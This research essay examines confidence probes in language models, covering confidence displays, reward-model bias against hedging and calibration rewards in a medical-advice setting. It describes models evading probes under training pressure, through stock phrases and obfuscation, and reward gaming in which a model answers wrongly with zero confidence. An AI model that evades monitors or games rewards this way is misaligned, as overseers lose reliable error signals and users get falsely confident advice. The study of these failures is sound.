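Keeping a signal private is therefore not enough to preserve it. After each round of training, the developer has to retest the probe and fit a new one if its performance has fallen.

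### The dispute over training on internals

The debate in 2026 is partly about whether developers should study these methods at all. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that they should in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he thinks experiments should settle whether activations are worse to train on than behaviour. He expects training to take the easiest route to a high reward, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. This would explain why Gemma learned to retract claims and the Stanford model learned to write stock phrases.

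Nanda is more worried about passing gradients through a probe and about replacing the probe every hundred steps or so. A new probe may still be able to read a model trained against one fixed probe, but if training keeps defeating each replacement, the model may end up with activations that no probe can read well. According to the July review, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that regularly retraining the probe made little difference to whether models were honest, but this result doesn't show what would happen after many more rounds.

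Critics reply that developers need some evidence that is unaffected by training. If training on answers hides a fault, a developer can check the written reasoning and then the activations. After training on activations, the developer has nothing further to check. Nanda answers that there are many ways to read activations, and some may keep working when others fail. One critic in the same discussion objects that AI companies should have to show that a method doesn't cause obfuscation, but would probably adopt a profitable one unless someone had already shown that it does.

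*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated training to natural selection. Suppose each update gives a model 100 new faults, of which a probe can detect 80, and training on the probe removes those 80. After five updates, the model has 100 faults and the probe detects none of them. Without that training, the model would have 500 faults, but the developer would see 400 of them and know something was wrong. The post proposes that companies run their evaluations on the version from before such training and make that version as widely available as the new one.

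Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Intentional design* sets out the company's aim of using interpretability to control what models learn, and in July 2026 it announced a private test of a training platform called Silico, along with a reproduction of the hallucination experiment. But *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* also supports its approach, arguing that editing a model's goals directly is much harder than detecting what it represents, so methods that change a model's internals will probably have to work through training.

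Byrnes's exception doesn't apply to language models, because they don't store beliefs and desires separately. He suggests that human brains do, and that rewards based on a belief, such as the belief that a friend is suffering, change only the desires. The reward then can't directly distort the belief it depends on. Byrnes also accepts that even a system with this separation would repeat an evasion it found by chance.

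The July review takes a position between the strict rule and free use, accepting training on a probe if the developer keeps other measures that are unlikely to fail along with it. A held-out probe, which never influences training, could be such a measure if the developer fits it on different data or at a different layer. But two probes can make the same mistake. If both had learned to treat orderly writing as a sign of a right answer, the Stanford model's stock phrases would have raised both scores, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The review therefore calls for more research on how closely different monitors' failures are related.

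Nanda also suspects that training on a model's internals to improve ordinary abilities damages auditing less than training on them to make the model safe. If so, using a hallucination probe to reward a model might leave lie detectors intact, but it could still make the probe itself useless for monitoring errors.

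## Would showing the signal to users create training pressure on it?

A probe's score can influence training even if the developer never adds it to the reward. Users who see a confidence display may rate confident answers more highly, keep them more often, or abandon a chatbot that often seems unsure. If the developer trains on those reactions, the model may learn to write whatever earns a confident display. The developer may instead change the display if the reactions guide product decisions. The commercial argument for keeping the signal private depends on user reactions having these effects.

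Researchers have measured several of the steps separately, but no single study seems to have shown the signal to real users, trained a model on their reactions, and measured how the model changed.

### How people react to displayed confidence

People respond to how confident an answer sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was either firm or plain, such as "The answer is", and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. A model trained only to increase users' reliance would therefore gain little by sounding more certain, but a lot by leaving out its doubts.

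According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the first-person hedges that made Kim and colleagues' participants more accurate also lowered their confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it. A developer that judged the hedges by those reactions would have removed them.

How people react to hedges depends on where the hedges appear. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging only the model's wrong contributions cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on acceptance of the right ones. When the model's entropy determined where hedges appeared, 13 of the 42 hedges were on right contributions, and the drop in acceptance of the wrong ones was no longer statistically significant.

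Some displays may even increase approval. Villavicencio and colleagues found that participants who saw no uncertainty information had the least confidence in the model's answers, at 3.24 out of 5. They suggest that the reasoning diagram raised confidence by making the model seem more transparent. A developer guided by this reaction would keep the diagram, although it made people check outside sources less.

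None of these experiments measured whether people would rate a confident chatbot more highly over months of use, or stop using a hesitant one. Relying on an answer is evidence of trust, but people may rely on an answer without giving it a thumbs-up.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Zhou and colleagues checked whether raters preferred certainty to hedging in public datasets of rated answers that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty. The differences are small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, since people and models often hedge when they know less.

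The reward model had a much stronger preference, with average scores of 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges. The replies had an opening phrase but no answer, so the scores don't show how much a hedge would affect the score compared with a correct fact.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had reward models compare two copies of the same answer, so the copies did not differ in quality. They added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even for answers that raters had originally rejected.

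Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some right and wrong answers. A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to the same answer without the hedge, but all five preferred the unhedged version. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training against such a reward model would encourage a model that was unsure about a 2,000 mg dose to leave the doubt out.

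This bias is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards, every reward model tended to score direct answers higher on questions where it could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't.

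Training on a judge's preferences can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images on another language model's preferences. Across three benchmarks, the trained model's use of "seems to be" and close variants rose from 100 occurrences to 407. Because training moves a model towards what its judge prefers, the effect of showing users the signal depends on whose reactions the developer collects and what those people like.

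### How reactions reach the model

At least one chatbot team has used ordinary users' reactions in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict whether a user will continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The team found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward because the chatbot could exploit their biases. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. If someone asks about a second paracetamol tablet without saying when they took the first, a good reply would ask when, and that bias would penalise it.

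The team still used the predictions to help rank several sampled responses, and kept the best-ranked ones as training examples. User reactions therefore influenced training, although the team doesn't report showing users a confidence display.

Product decisions can have a similar effect without any training, as when the Weather Channel raised low chances of rain in its forecasts to suit viewers. A chatbot company could raise the percentages it displays, or the threshold for showing a warning, after seeing that warnings drive customers away.

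There is stronger evidence that preference training makes models sound more certain. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 and the version trained to follow instructions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained on human preferences did the reverse. Leng and colleagues found that preference-trained models gave mostly high confidence scores, while the same models before that training used more of the scale.

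One experiment by Leng and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when a judge can see a model's confidence. In ordinary preference training, the prompts did not ask for a confidence score. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the answer and the stated confidence together. For Llama3-8B, adding these requests raised the calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. Results for Mistral-7B were more mixed.

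The researchers then retrained the reward model to reward high confidence on answers raters had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. The table gives the calibration error of Llama3-8B's direct answers on three of the six datasets.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts did not ask for confidence | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.425 |
| Original reward model saw the confidence | 0.222 | 0.096 | 0.548 |
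| Retrained reward model saw the confidence | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.399 |

Showing a model's written confidence to a reward model made the model's calibration worse when the reward model gave higher scores to high confidence, and better when it rewarded appropriate confidence. However, the experiment didn't include users or a probe.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. It raises the possibility that training on users' preference for assurance contributes to this gap.

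### Training a model to state honest confidence

A developer doesn't have to leave stated confidence to users' tastes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained it deliberately with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

R = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, used as a penalty.

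Suppose that an answer has a probability *p* of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model does best by setting *q* = *p*, which makes the last term zero and leaves *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

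The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt at *p* = 0.6 has an expected reward of

−0.6 × 0.4² − 0.4 × 0.6² = −0.24

but a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and saying so.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a small Qwen2.5 model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. Accuracy also collapsed when they replaced the Brier penalty with log loss, another proper scoring rule.

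Including correctness isn't always enough, because the penalty can still be too large. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

which is negative whenever *p* is below one half.

| Reward | Honest attempt at *p* = 0.6 | Honest attempt at *p* = 0.3 | Deliberately wrong, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
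| RLCR | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |

With the doubled penalty, a model should try the easier questions and give up on the hard ones. Tan and colleagues found roughly this pattern on questions with some of the source material removed. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward caused almost no loss on one mathematics dataset and a total collapse on another. Training therefore doesn't always lead a model to exploit the loophole, and a successful trial on one dataset doesn't prove a reward is safe.

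Tan and colleagues set out three conditions for a reward that gives a model no reason to fail on purpose. Higher stated confidence must increase the reward for right answers and reduce it for wrong ones, reporting its true confidence must maximize the model's expected reward, and the expected reward for honest reporting must rise with the chance of being right. RLCR meets all three, but giving its Brier penalty any more weight would break the third.

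Rewards that meet these conditions can still favour errors in one direction. RLCR penalises a report that is ten points too high as much as one that is ten points too low, but Tan and colleagues built other rewards that penalise errors in one direction less. Models trained with these rewards mostly leaned in that direction. A developer could use such a reward to follow Warren and colleagues' suggestion of erring towards low confidence, or to make a product sound more certain.

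### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for training on correctness alone. On mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, with almost the same accuracy.

The model trained on the paragraph questions was less reliable on six unfamiliar datasets, where its calibration error averaged 0.21. That was still much better than the 0.46 after training on correctness alone, or the 0.38 from a linear probe on the correctness-trained model. The model trained on the paragraph questions also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidence in the different answers often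 totaled more than 100%.

A later comparison, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), found a larger loss of accuracy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, scored 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% when rewarded for correctness alone. Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. With this method the model scored 56.7%, recovering more than half of the loss, and its calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

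RLCR can also correct the average confidence without making it much more informative about individual answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of answers before this kind of training. As they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUC did not rise. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

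This happens because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model tries, and it pushes towards each value in proportion to how often the model uses it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "90%" in 99 of 100 samples and "30%" in one. The expected Brier penalty is much lower for "30%" (0.21) than for "90%" (0.57), but the push towards "30%" is about 25 times weaker than if the model used the two values equally often.

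Wang and colleagues therefore showed the model a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers per question and set each answer's target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeded 60% of the time, the target was 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and its AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Even without the preparation, the RLCR-trained model had a higher AUC on the test questions than the original model, which scored 0.72, so the training did change the model's ranking in at least some cases.

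### What approval would do to an honest reward

A simple calculation shows how users' approval could distort confidence trained in this way. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that users like high confidence, and that their ratings add λ*q* to the RLCR reward. The expected reward becomes

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)² + λ*q*

Its slope with respect to *q* is −2(*q* − *p*) + λ, which is zero at

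*q* = *p* + λ/2

If λ is 0.2 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 70%. Its expected reward is then 0.49, slightly more than the 0.48 it would get for honestly reporting 60%.

This distortion adds ten points to the score of every answer whose true score is 90% or less, so those answers keep their order. A monitor that only ranks them would lose nothing, and a developer that measured the error could subtract it. But answers with true scores above 90% would all show 100%, so the differences between them would disappear.

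Approval that depends on a threshold would do more damage. Suppose users mostly want to see at least 80%, and reaching that figure earns a bonus of 0.05. Raising an honest 60% to 80% increases the expected squared-error penalty by only 0.2² = 0.04, so the bonus outweighs it. Every answer with a true probability between about 58% and 80% would then show 80%. Rescaling could not separate these answers again, because a probable answer and one close to a coin flip would show the same number.

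### Why a probe's score is harder to reach

These calculations apply to stated confidence, which training can change directly because the model writes it. Training on users' ratings could change a probe's score only indirectly, by changing the model.

Suppose people see a probe's score beside each answer and rate the answer higher when the score is reassuring. A reward model trained on those ratings might learn which kinds of writing tend to get reassuring scores, even without access to the scores. Training would then encourage that writing, much as the Stanford project's model learned to write the stock phrases that its probe associated with right answers.

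Each step would weaken the effect. The display has to change people's ratings, the reward model has to detect that pattern among everything else that affects ratings, and imitating the writing has to be easier for the model to learn than answering correctly. Nobody seems to have measured how much pressure would remain. It would probably be weaker than if the score were part of the reward, but a chatbot trained on many millions of ratings could still pick up a small effect.

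Hiding the score from users would remove this source of training pressure but not others. Raters and reward models already penalise hedged answers in products that show no probe score, and training on those judgements could make the probe drift. The case for reserving the score for oversight therefore depends on how much pressure displaying it would add, which researchers haven't measured.

### Pressure to be accurate

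Public display can also push a developer towards accuracy, because users react to mistakes as well as to confidence. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether an answer was correct, average trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. That 1.87-point difference is about 12 times the extra 0.15 points of trust that participants lost after high-confidence displays. Users who learn whether answers are correct therefore give a developer a much stronger reason to improve accuracy than to make the model look confident.

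Zhou and colleagues also found that overconfident wording can keep hurting people's decisions after the wording becomes reliable. They gave people 50 questions, with feedback after each decision to rely on the system or look up the answer. When the wording matched the answers' correctness, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, five wrong answers among the first 20 came with confident wording. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the rounds with this faulty wording and only 86% in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable. A third group saw five right answers with hedges. They chose correctly only 66% of the time at first, but recovered to 98%.

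A company that cares about long-term use thus has a reason not to overstate confidence, provided that its users discover the errors. The approval example can include this. Suppose that users discover a share *d* of wrong answers, and that each discovery takes *q* off the reward. The best report becomes

*q* = *p* + [λ − *d*(1 − *p*)]/2

With *p* = 0.6 and λ = 0.2, the two pressures cancel if users discover half of the errors. If they discover one in ten, the best report is 68%, close to the 70% that is best if they discover none. Programmers would therefore put more pressure on a developer to be honest than patients would, because patients may never discover an error.

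Outsiders can make up for some of the missing feedback. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* measured a nine-point gap because the models stated a number that researchers could compare with the right answers. Outside researchers could test a probe's score the same way only if the developer displayed it, and a newspaper or regulator could then report the result.

But this pressure improves only what outsiders measure. A display can have low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones, so outsiders would also have to publish its AUC for each kind of question users ask.

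## Can users be served without giving up the monitor?

An audit describes a model's answers in general, but a user asking about paracetamol needs to know whether one particular answer is reliable. If the developer has evidence that this answer is doubtful and presents it as firm anyway, the user takes a risk that only the developer could see. The user can object to that whether or not confidence displays raise average accuracy, just as a patient can resent not being warned of a danger even if most patients would have ignored the warning.

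Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at OpenAI and UK AISI, come close to this view in their position paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They call for systems that convey calibrated uncertainty, and they doubt that educating users can achieve much while the systems themselves encourage overreliance. But they accept that computing a language model's uncertainty reliably is still difficult.

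American healthcare providers make a related argument about responsibility. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If responsibility follows information in this way, a confidence score informs patients about the risk, but it can also shift the decision, and some of the blame, to patients who can't judge a dose.

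The users' claim depends on the developer having good evidence. If a probe performs near chance on dosing questions, the developer has nothing worth disclosing, and showing users a reassuring score from it would be worse than showing them nothing. Even an accurate score can mislead a reader who takes high confidence to mean that the system has checked its work, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees did. A developer could try to escape the duty to disclose by never testing a probe. That is a poor excuse in a medical product, where mistakes are dangerous and running a probe takes little compute, so the developer arguably has a duty to test one too.

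Another reply is that the duty can be met without giving users a number. A doctor who is unsure of a dose can say so, look it up or send the patient to a pharmacist, and few patients would feel cheated if the doctor gave no percentage. A chatbot can do much the same, as long as its behaviour reflects its internal uncertainty and it explains any refusal.

Nobody seems to have published a general defence of withholding uncertainty scores. OpenAI's case for hiding o1's reasoning comes closest, and even there the company tried to include the useful parts of the reasoning in the answer. Users have a strong objection to answers that sound more certain than the model is, but a weaker claim to the scores themselves, because a product can convey uncertainty honestly in other ways.

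### What the law requires

European and American rules ask for information about reliability, but none of the provisions below demands a confidence figure for each answer.

The European Commission's *Article 13* covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must give deployers instructions that state its level of accuracy, the metrics used and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The stated level could be a single figure for all answers, such as "right on 94% of test questions". Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps deployers interpret the output. A provider could supply a confidence score for that purpose, but it doesn't have to. Because the instructions are for deployers, a pharmacy chain using the system would receive them, but its customers might not.

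The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness is a modest aim, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

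These duties do not apply yet. After this year's amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The later date applies to medical devices. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to change how the Act treats these devices, so the devices must meet both its high-risk requirements and EU device law, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an update from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

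The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software for health professionals doesn't legally count as a device. One condition is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by explaining in plain language how they validated the software and by having its output show relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, such as missing or corrupted data.

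The second recommendation comes closer to a warning about an individual answer than anything in Article 13 does, but its examples concern the inputs. A note such as "No weight recorded for this child" would satisfy it. The FDA doesn't ask for an estimate such as "31% likely to be right". The guidance also warns against information overload, and it excludes urgent decisions from this route because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

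Software that advises patients or caregivers counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some device software. The agency has often faced pressure to require less. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the guidance's 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed unnecessary conditions.

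Rules for generative AI medical devices are still undecided. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August and asked for comments on risk assessment and on monitoring devices after release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's plan to consider how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that tells a patient what to take acts more independently than one that drafts a reply for a pharmacist, even if a wrong dose would do the same harm.

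### Acting on doubt without showing it

A developer can use the signal to decide what the user receives, most simply by withholding doubtful answers. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, tested this on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. The model answered 84.4% of trivia questions correctly. When they withheld the quarter of answers with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 92.6%.

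For 100 questions, the 75 answers that remain include

75 × 0.926 ≈ 69

right ones and about 6 wrong ones. The 25 withheld answers therefore included about 15 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Users escape nearly two thirds of the errors but lose almost a fifth of the correct answers. On school mathematics problems the signals performed close to chance, so withholding would have discarded right and wrong answers alike.

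The type of doubt mattered too. Counting the hedging words in a reply was almost useless for finding wrong answers, but it identified about half of the questions that had no answer. A service may need separate signals for questions the model can't answer and questions nobody could answer as asked.

Even if users never see the probe's score, training can still push the model to evade the probe. Suppose users give a thumbs-down whenever the service withholds an answer. A doubtful draft can then get a good rating only if its score is below the threshold, so training on those ratings rewards doubtful drafts that score low. The developer can avoid this by leaving such ratings out of training, or by having people judge each draft before the system decides whether to release it.

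When the doubt comes from the user's wording, asking a question may be better than refusing. Someone who asks about taking a second 500 mg of paracetamol can say when they took the first. But questions also seem to make people less wary. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing an apartment or a door lock. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three plans, two of which broke a requirement, for example by offering installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

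People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more of the flawed plans unchanged (52% against 39%), but also more of the sound plans (76% against 61%). They accepted flawed plans more often when the flaw was in a part that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

The experiment fixed the number of flaws, so it measured the cost of asking without the benefit of a better answer. Its figures still give a rough break-even point. If a share *e*₀ of answers is flawed without questions and *e*₁ with them, users accept fewer flawed answers when

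0.52*e*₁ < 0.39*e*₀

or when *e*₁ is below three quarters of *e*₀. Questions therefore have to prevent at least a quarter of the errors. Asking for the time of the first tablet could easily do that where the missing time was the only problem. It wouldn't help a model that doesn't know the single-dose limit, and the user might then check the dose less carefully.

Sources let users check an answer without relying on the model's estimate of itself. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones, but its own result is less encouraging. Twenty-six researchers edited model-written text with ordinary citations and with an interface that splits an answer into claims and marks those that the source papers don't support. They trusted the model less when they used the more detailed interface,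 but relied on its text just as much. They were short of time, and the extra information cluttered the screen. Similarly, a link to the leaflet may formally satisfy the users' claim while few people open it.

### Showing less, or showing fewer people

Coarse bands, such as "usually right" and "check this first", are easier to verify than percentages. If an auditor checks 1,200 answers spread evenly over three bands, each band has 400, and the standard error around an accuracy of 90% is

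√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. If the same answers are spread over 50 different percentages, each percentage has 24 and the standard error is about six points.

Bands hide detail, so a user with a dangerous question can't tell 81% from 94% if both fall in the same band. If approval depends on which band an answer falls in, it could also push scores just over a boundary. A developer can look for this by plotting the scores after each update and checking whether they bunch above a boundary. Nobody seems to have compared bands with percentages from the same probe, so the case for bands rests mostly on their practical advantages.

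Another option is to show scores only to deployers and professionals. They have more opportunity than patients to learn what a score means, and a contract can keep their reactions out of training. But a pharmacy chain choosing between two models may prefer the one that seems more confident, which gives developers a commercial reason to inflate the scores unless the chain checks them against outcomes. Patients benefit only if the professional acts on the warning, and the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial still followed planted errors.

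### Keeping users' reactions out of training

A developer that shows scores to everyone could still keep the display from influencing training. It would record whether a score was on the screen when a user rated, copied or abandoned an answer, and exclude feedback given while one was showing. To still get ratings, it could hide the score in a random tenth of conversations and train only on feedback from those. The standard error of an average rating would then be about 3.2 (√10) times as large as with all the data. The conversations have to be chosen at random because people who switch the display off may like confident answers more than people who leave it on.

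This separation can be incomplete. Users who have learned from the display to distrust dosing answers will carry that distrust into conversations without it. Product decisions based on users' reactions can also favour low scores, even if the training data doesn't change. Raters and reward models already rate confident wording more highly, and the exclusion does nothing about that. The precaution takes little effort, but no published experiment seems to have measured how much it helps.

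Published audits need less separation from the monitor. An auditor could receive the scores confidentially and publish only each model version's calibration and AUC by topic. The public could then learn whether a private signal works without seeing the scores themselves. The risk to the monitor is low as long as the audit questions stay out of training.

### Why two probes may fail together

The most direct way to have both a display and a monitor is to train two probes. Users see the display probe's score. The monitoring probe scores the same answers, but its output never reaches users, raters or the training system. If reactions to the display train the model to keep the displayed score low, the monitoring probe should still detect the errors.

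Using one probe for display and another for monitoring works only if the two respond to different things. In the earlier example, the display probe applied weights of (0.8, 0.3, −1) to activations of (2, −1, 0.5), and one training step against it lowered its estimated probability of error from 69% to 61%. The same step affects two possible monitoring probes differently.

| Monitoring probe's weights | Estimate before the step | Estimate after the step |
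|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.5, −0.8) | 79% | 74% |
| (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) | 79% | 79% |

The first one falls because its weights partly point in the same direction as the display probe's. Multiplying the two sets of weights entry by entry and adding the results gives

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.5) + (−1) × (−0.8) = 1.13

For the second probe the sum is zero, so a push against the display probe leaves it unchanged.

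Giving the two probes unrelated weights isn't enough, though, because users' reactions would mainly shape the model's text, and stock phrases like the Stanford model's could lower both probes' estimates of error. Probes trained on the same labels also learn the same labelling mistakes. Both may miss errors the model makes consistently, or stop working after the same round of training.

Suppose that each probe misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, both probes miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is

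0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

or 12%, three times as many. Different training labels, a different layer or a probe on a second model may lower the correlation, but the developer has to measure it. It also has to find out whether the correlation rises under pressure.

To do so, the developer can train a copy of the model against the display probe and check how this affects the other probe. Experts first label answers from the original model, and the developer measures both probes on them. The developer then trains one copy with the display probe's score in the reward and a second copy identically but without that score, because ordinary training can weaken a probe too. Finally, experts label fresh answers from both copies without seeing any probe scores. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of errors caught.

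| Model | Display probe | Monitoring probe, if it survives | Monitoring probe, if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Trained without the score | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Trained against the display probe | 25% | 75% | 30% |

With 400 labelled errors per model, the standard error is about two percentage points, so chance could easily explain a difference between 75% and 77%, but not a result of 30%. The developer should also compare false alarms, since a probe that flags everything catches every error. Finally, the developer should separately count the errors that the display probe now scores as safe, because the monitor is meant to catch those.

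This test puts more pressure on the monitoring probe than showing scores to users would. A probe that still works after the test would probably also work under pressure from users' reactions, but one that fails might still work under that weaker pressure. A more realistic test would train on ratings from people who had seen the scores. Nobody seems to have published either test for a pair of uncertainty probes. The nearest evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues, whose detection probes kept working after training on other probes, though those mainly graded corrections.

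### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the user gains | Risk to the monitor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold doubtful answers | Fewer errors, but also fewer right answers | Ratings that punish refusals reward low scores | Good for some question types (Tomani and colleagues) |
| Ask a clarifying question | A better answer if a fact was missing | Similar, if users dislike questions | People then accept more flawed answers (Zheng and colleagues) |
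| Offer sources | A way to check | Low if every answer has them | Mixed (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) |
| Show coarse bands | A simple warning | Scores may bunch above a boundary | No direct comparison with percentages |
| Show professionals only | Protection if the professional acts | Buyers may prefer confident-looking models | Little on probe scores |
| Use separate probes | A full display | Both may fail together | No direct test |
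| Exclude feedback given under a display | A full display | Leaks through product decisions | No direct test |
| Publish audits | Knowledge of the system in general | Low if the questions stay private | Long use in weather forecasting |

The designs that give users the most have the least supporting evidence. But most of the designs can be combined, and a product can handle different questions differently.

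### A medical question service

Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day from the public, 2,000 of them about doses or drug interactions, and clinicians can review some answers before they go out. The model is wrong on 5% of the dose and interaction questions and 5% of the rest. For both groups, a probe catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right answers. All these figures are invented.

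The probe flags 1,350 answers a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 67.5 hours, so the service has to choose. If it sends only the flagged dosing answers to clinicians, they receive 270, which takes 13.5 hours. Suppose they correct 90% of the 80 errors among these and spoil 2% of the 190 right answers. The number of wrong dosing answers that reach users falls from 100 to

20 + 8 + 4 = 32

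The 20 are errors the probe missed. The 2,000 mg reply might well be one of them, so the service should also run a program that compares every dose with published limits.

Some questions shouldn't reach this stage. If a message suggests an overdose or another emergency, the service should direct the user to urgent care at once, because a review queue is too slow. If a necessary fact is missing, such as the time of the last tablet, the service should ask the user for it, then run the same checks on the model's new answer.

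A user whose answer is in the queue doesn't need a percentage, which they could misread as a measure of safety. The service can tell them that it isn't sure enough of the answer to send it unchecked, that a clinician will reply, and that they should follow the leaflet until then. The probe also flags 1,080 of the other 8,000 answers, and the service can send these with a "check this" label and a link to a source. The label should include a note that about three in ten such answers contain a mistake.

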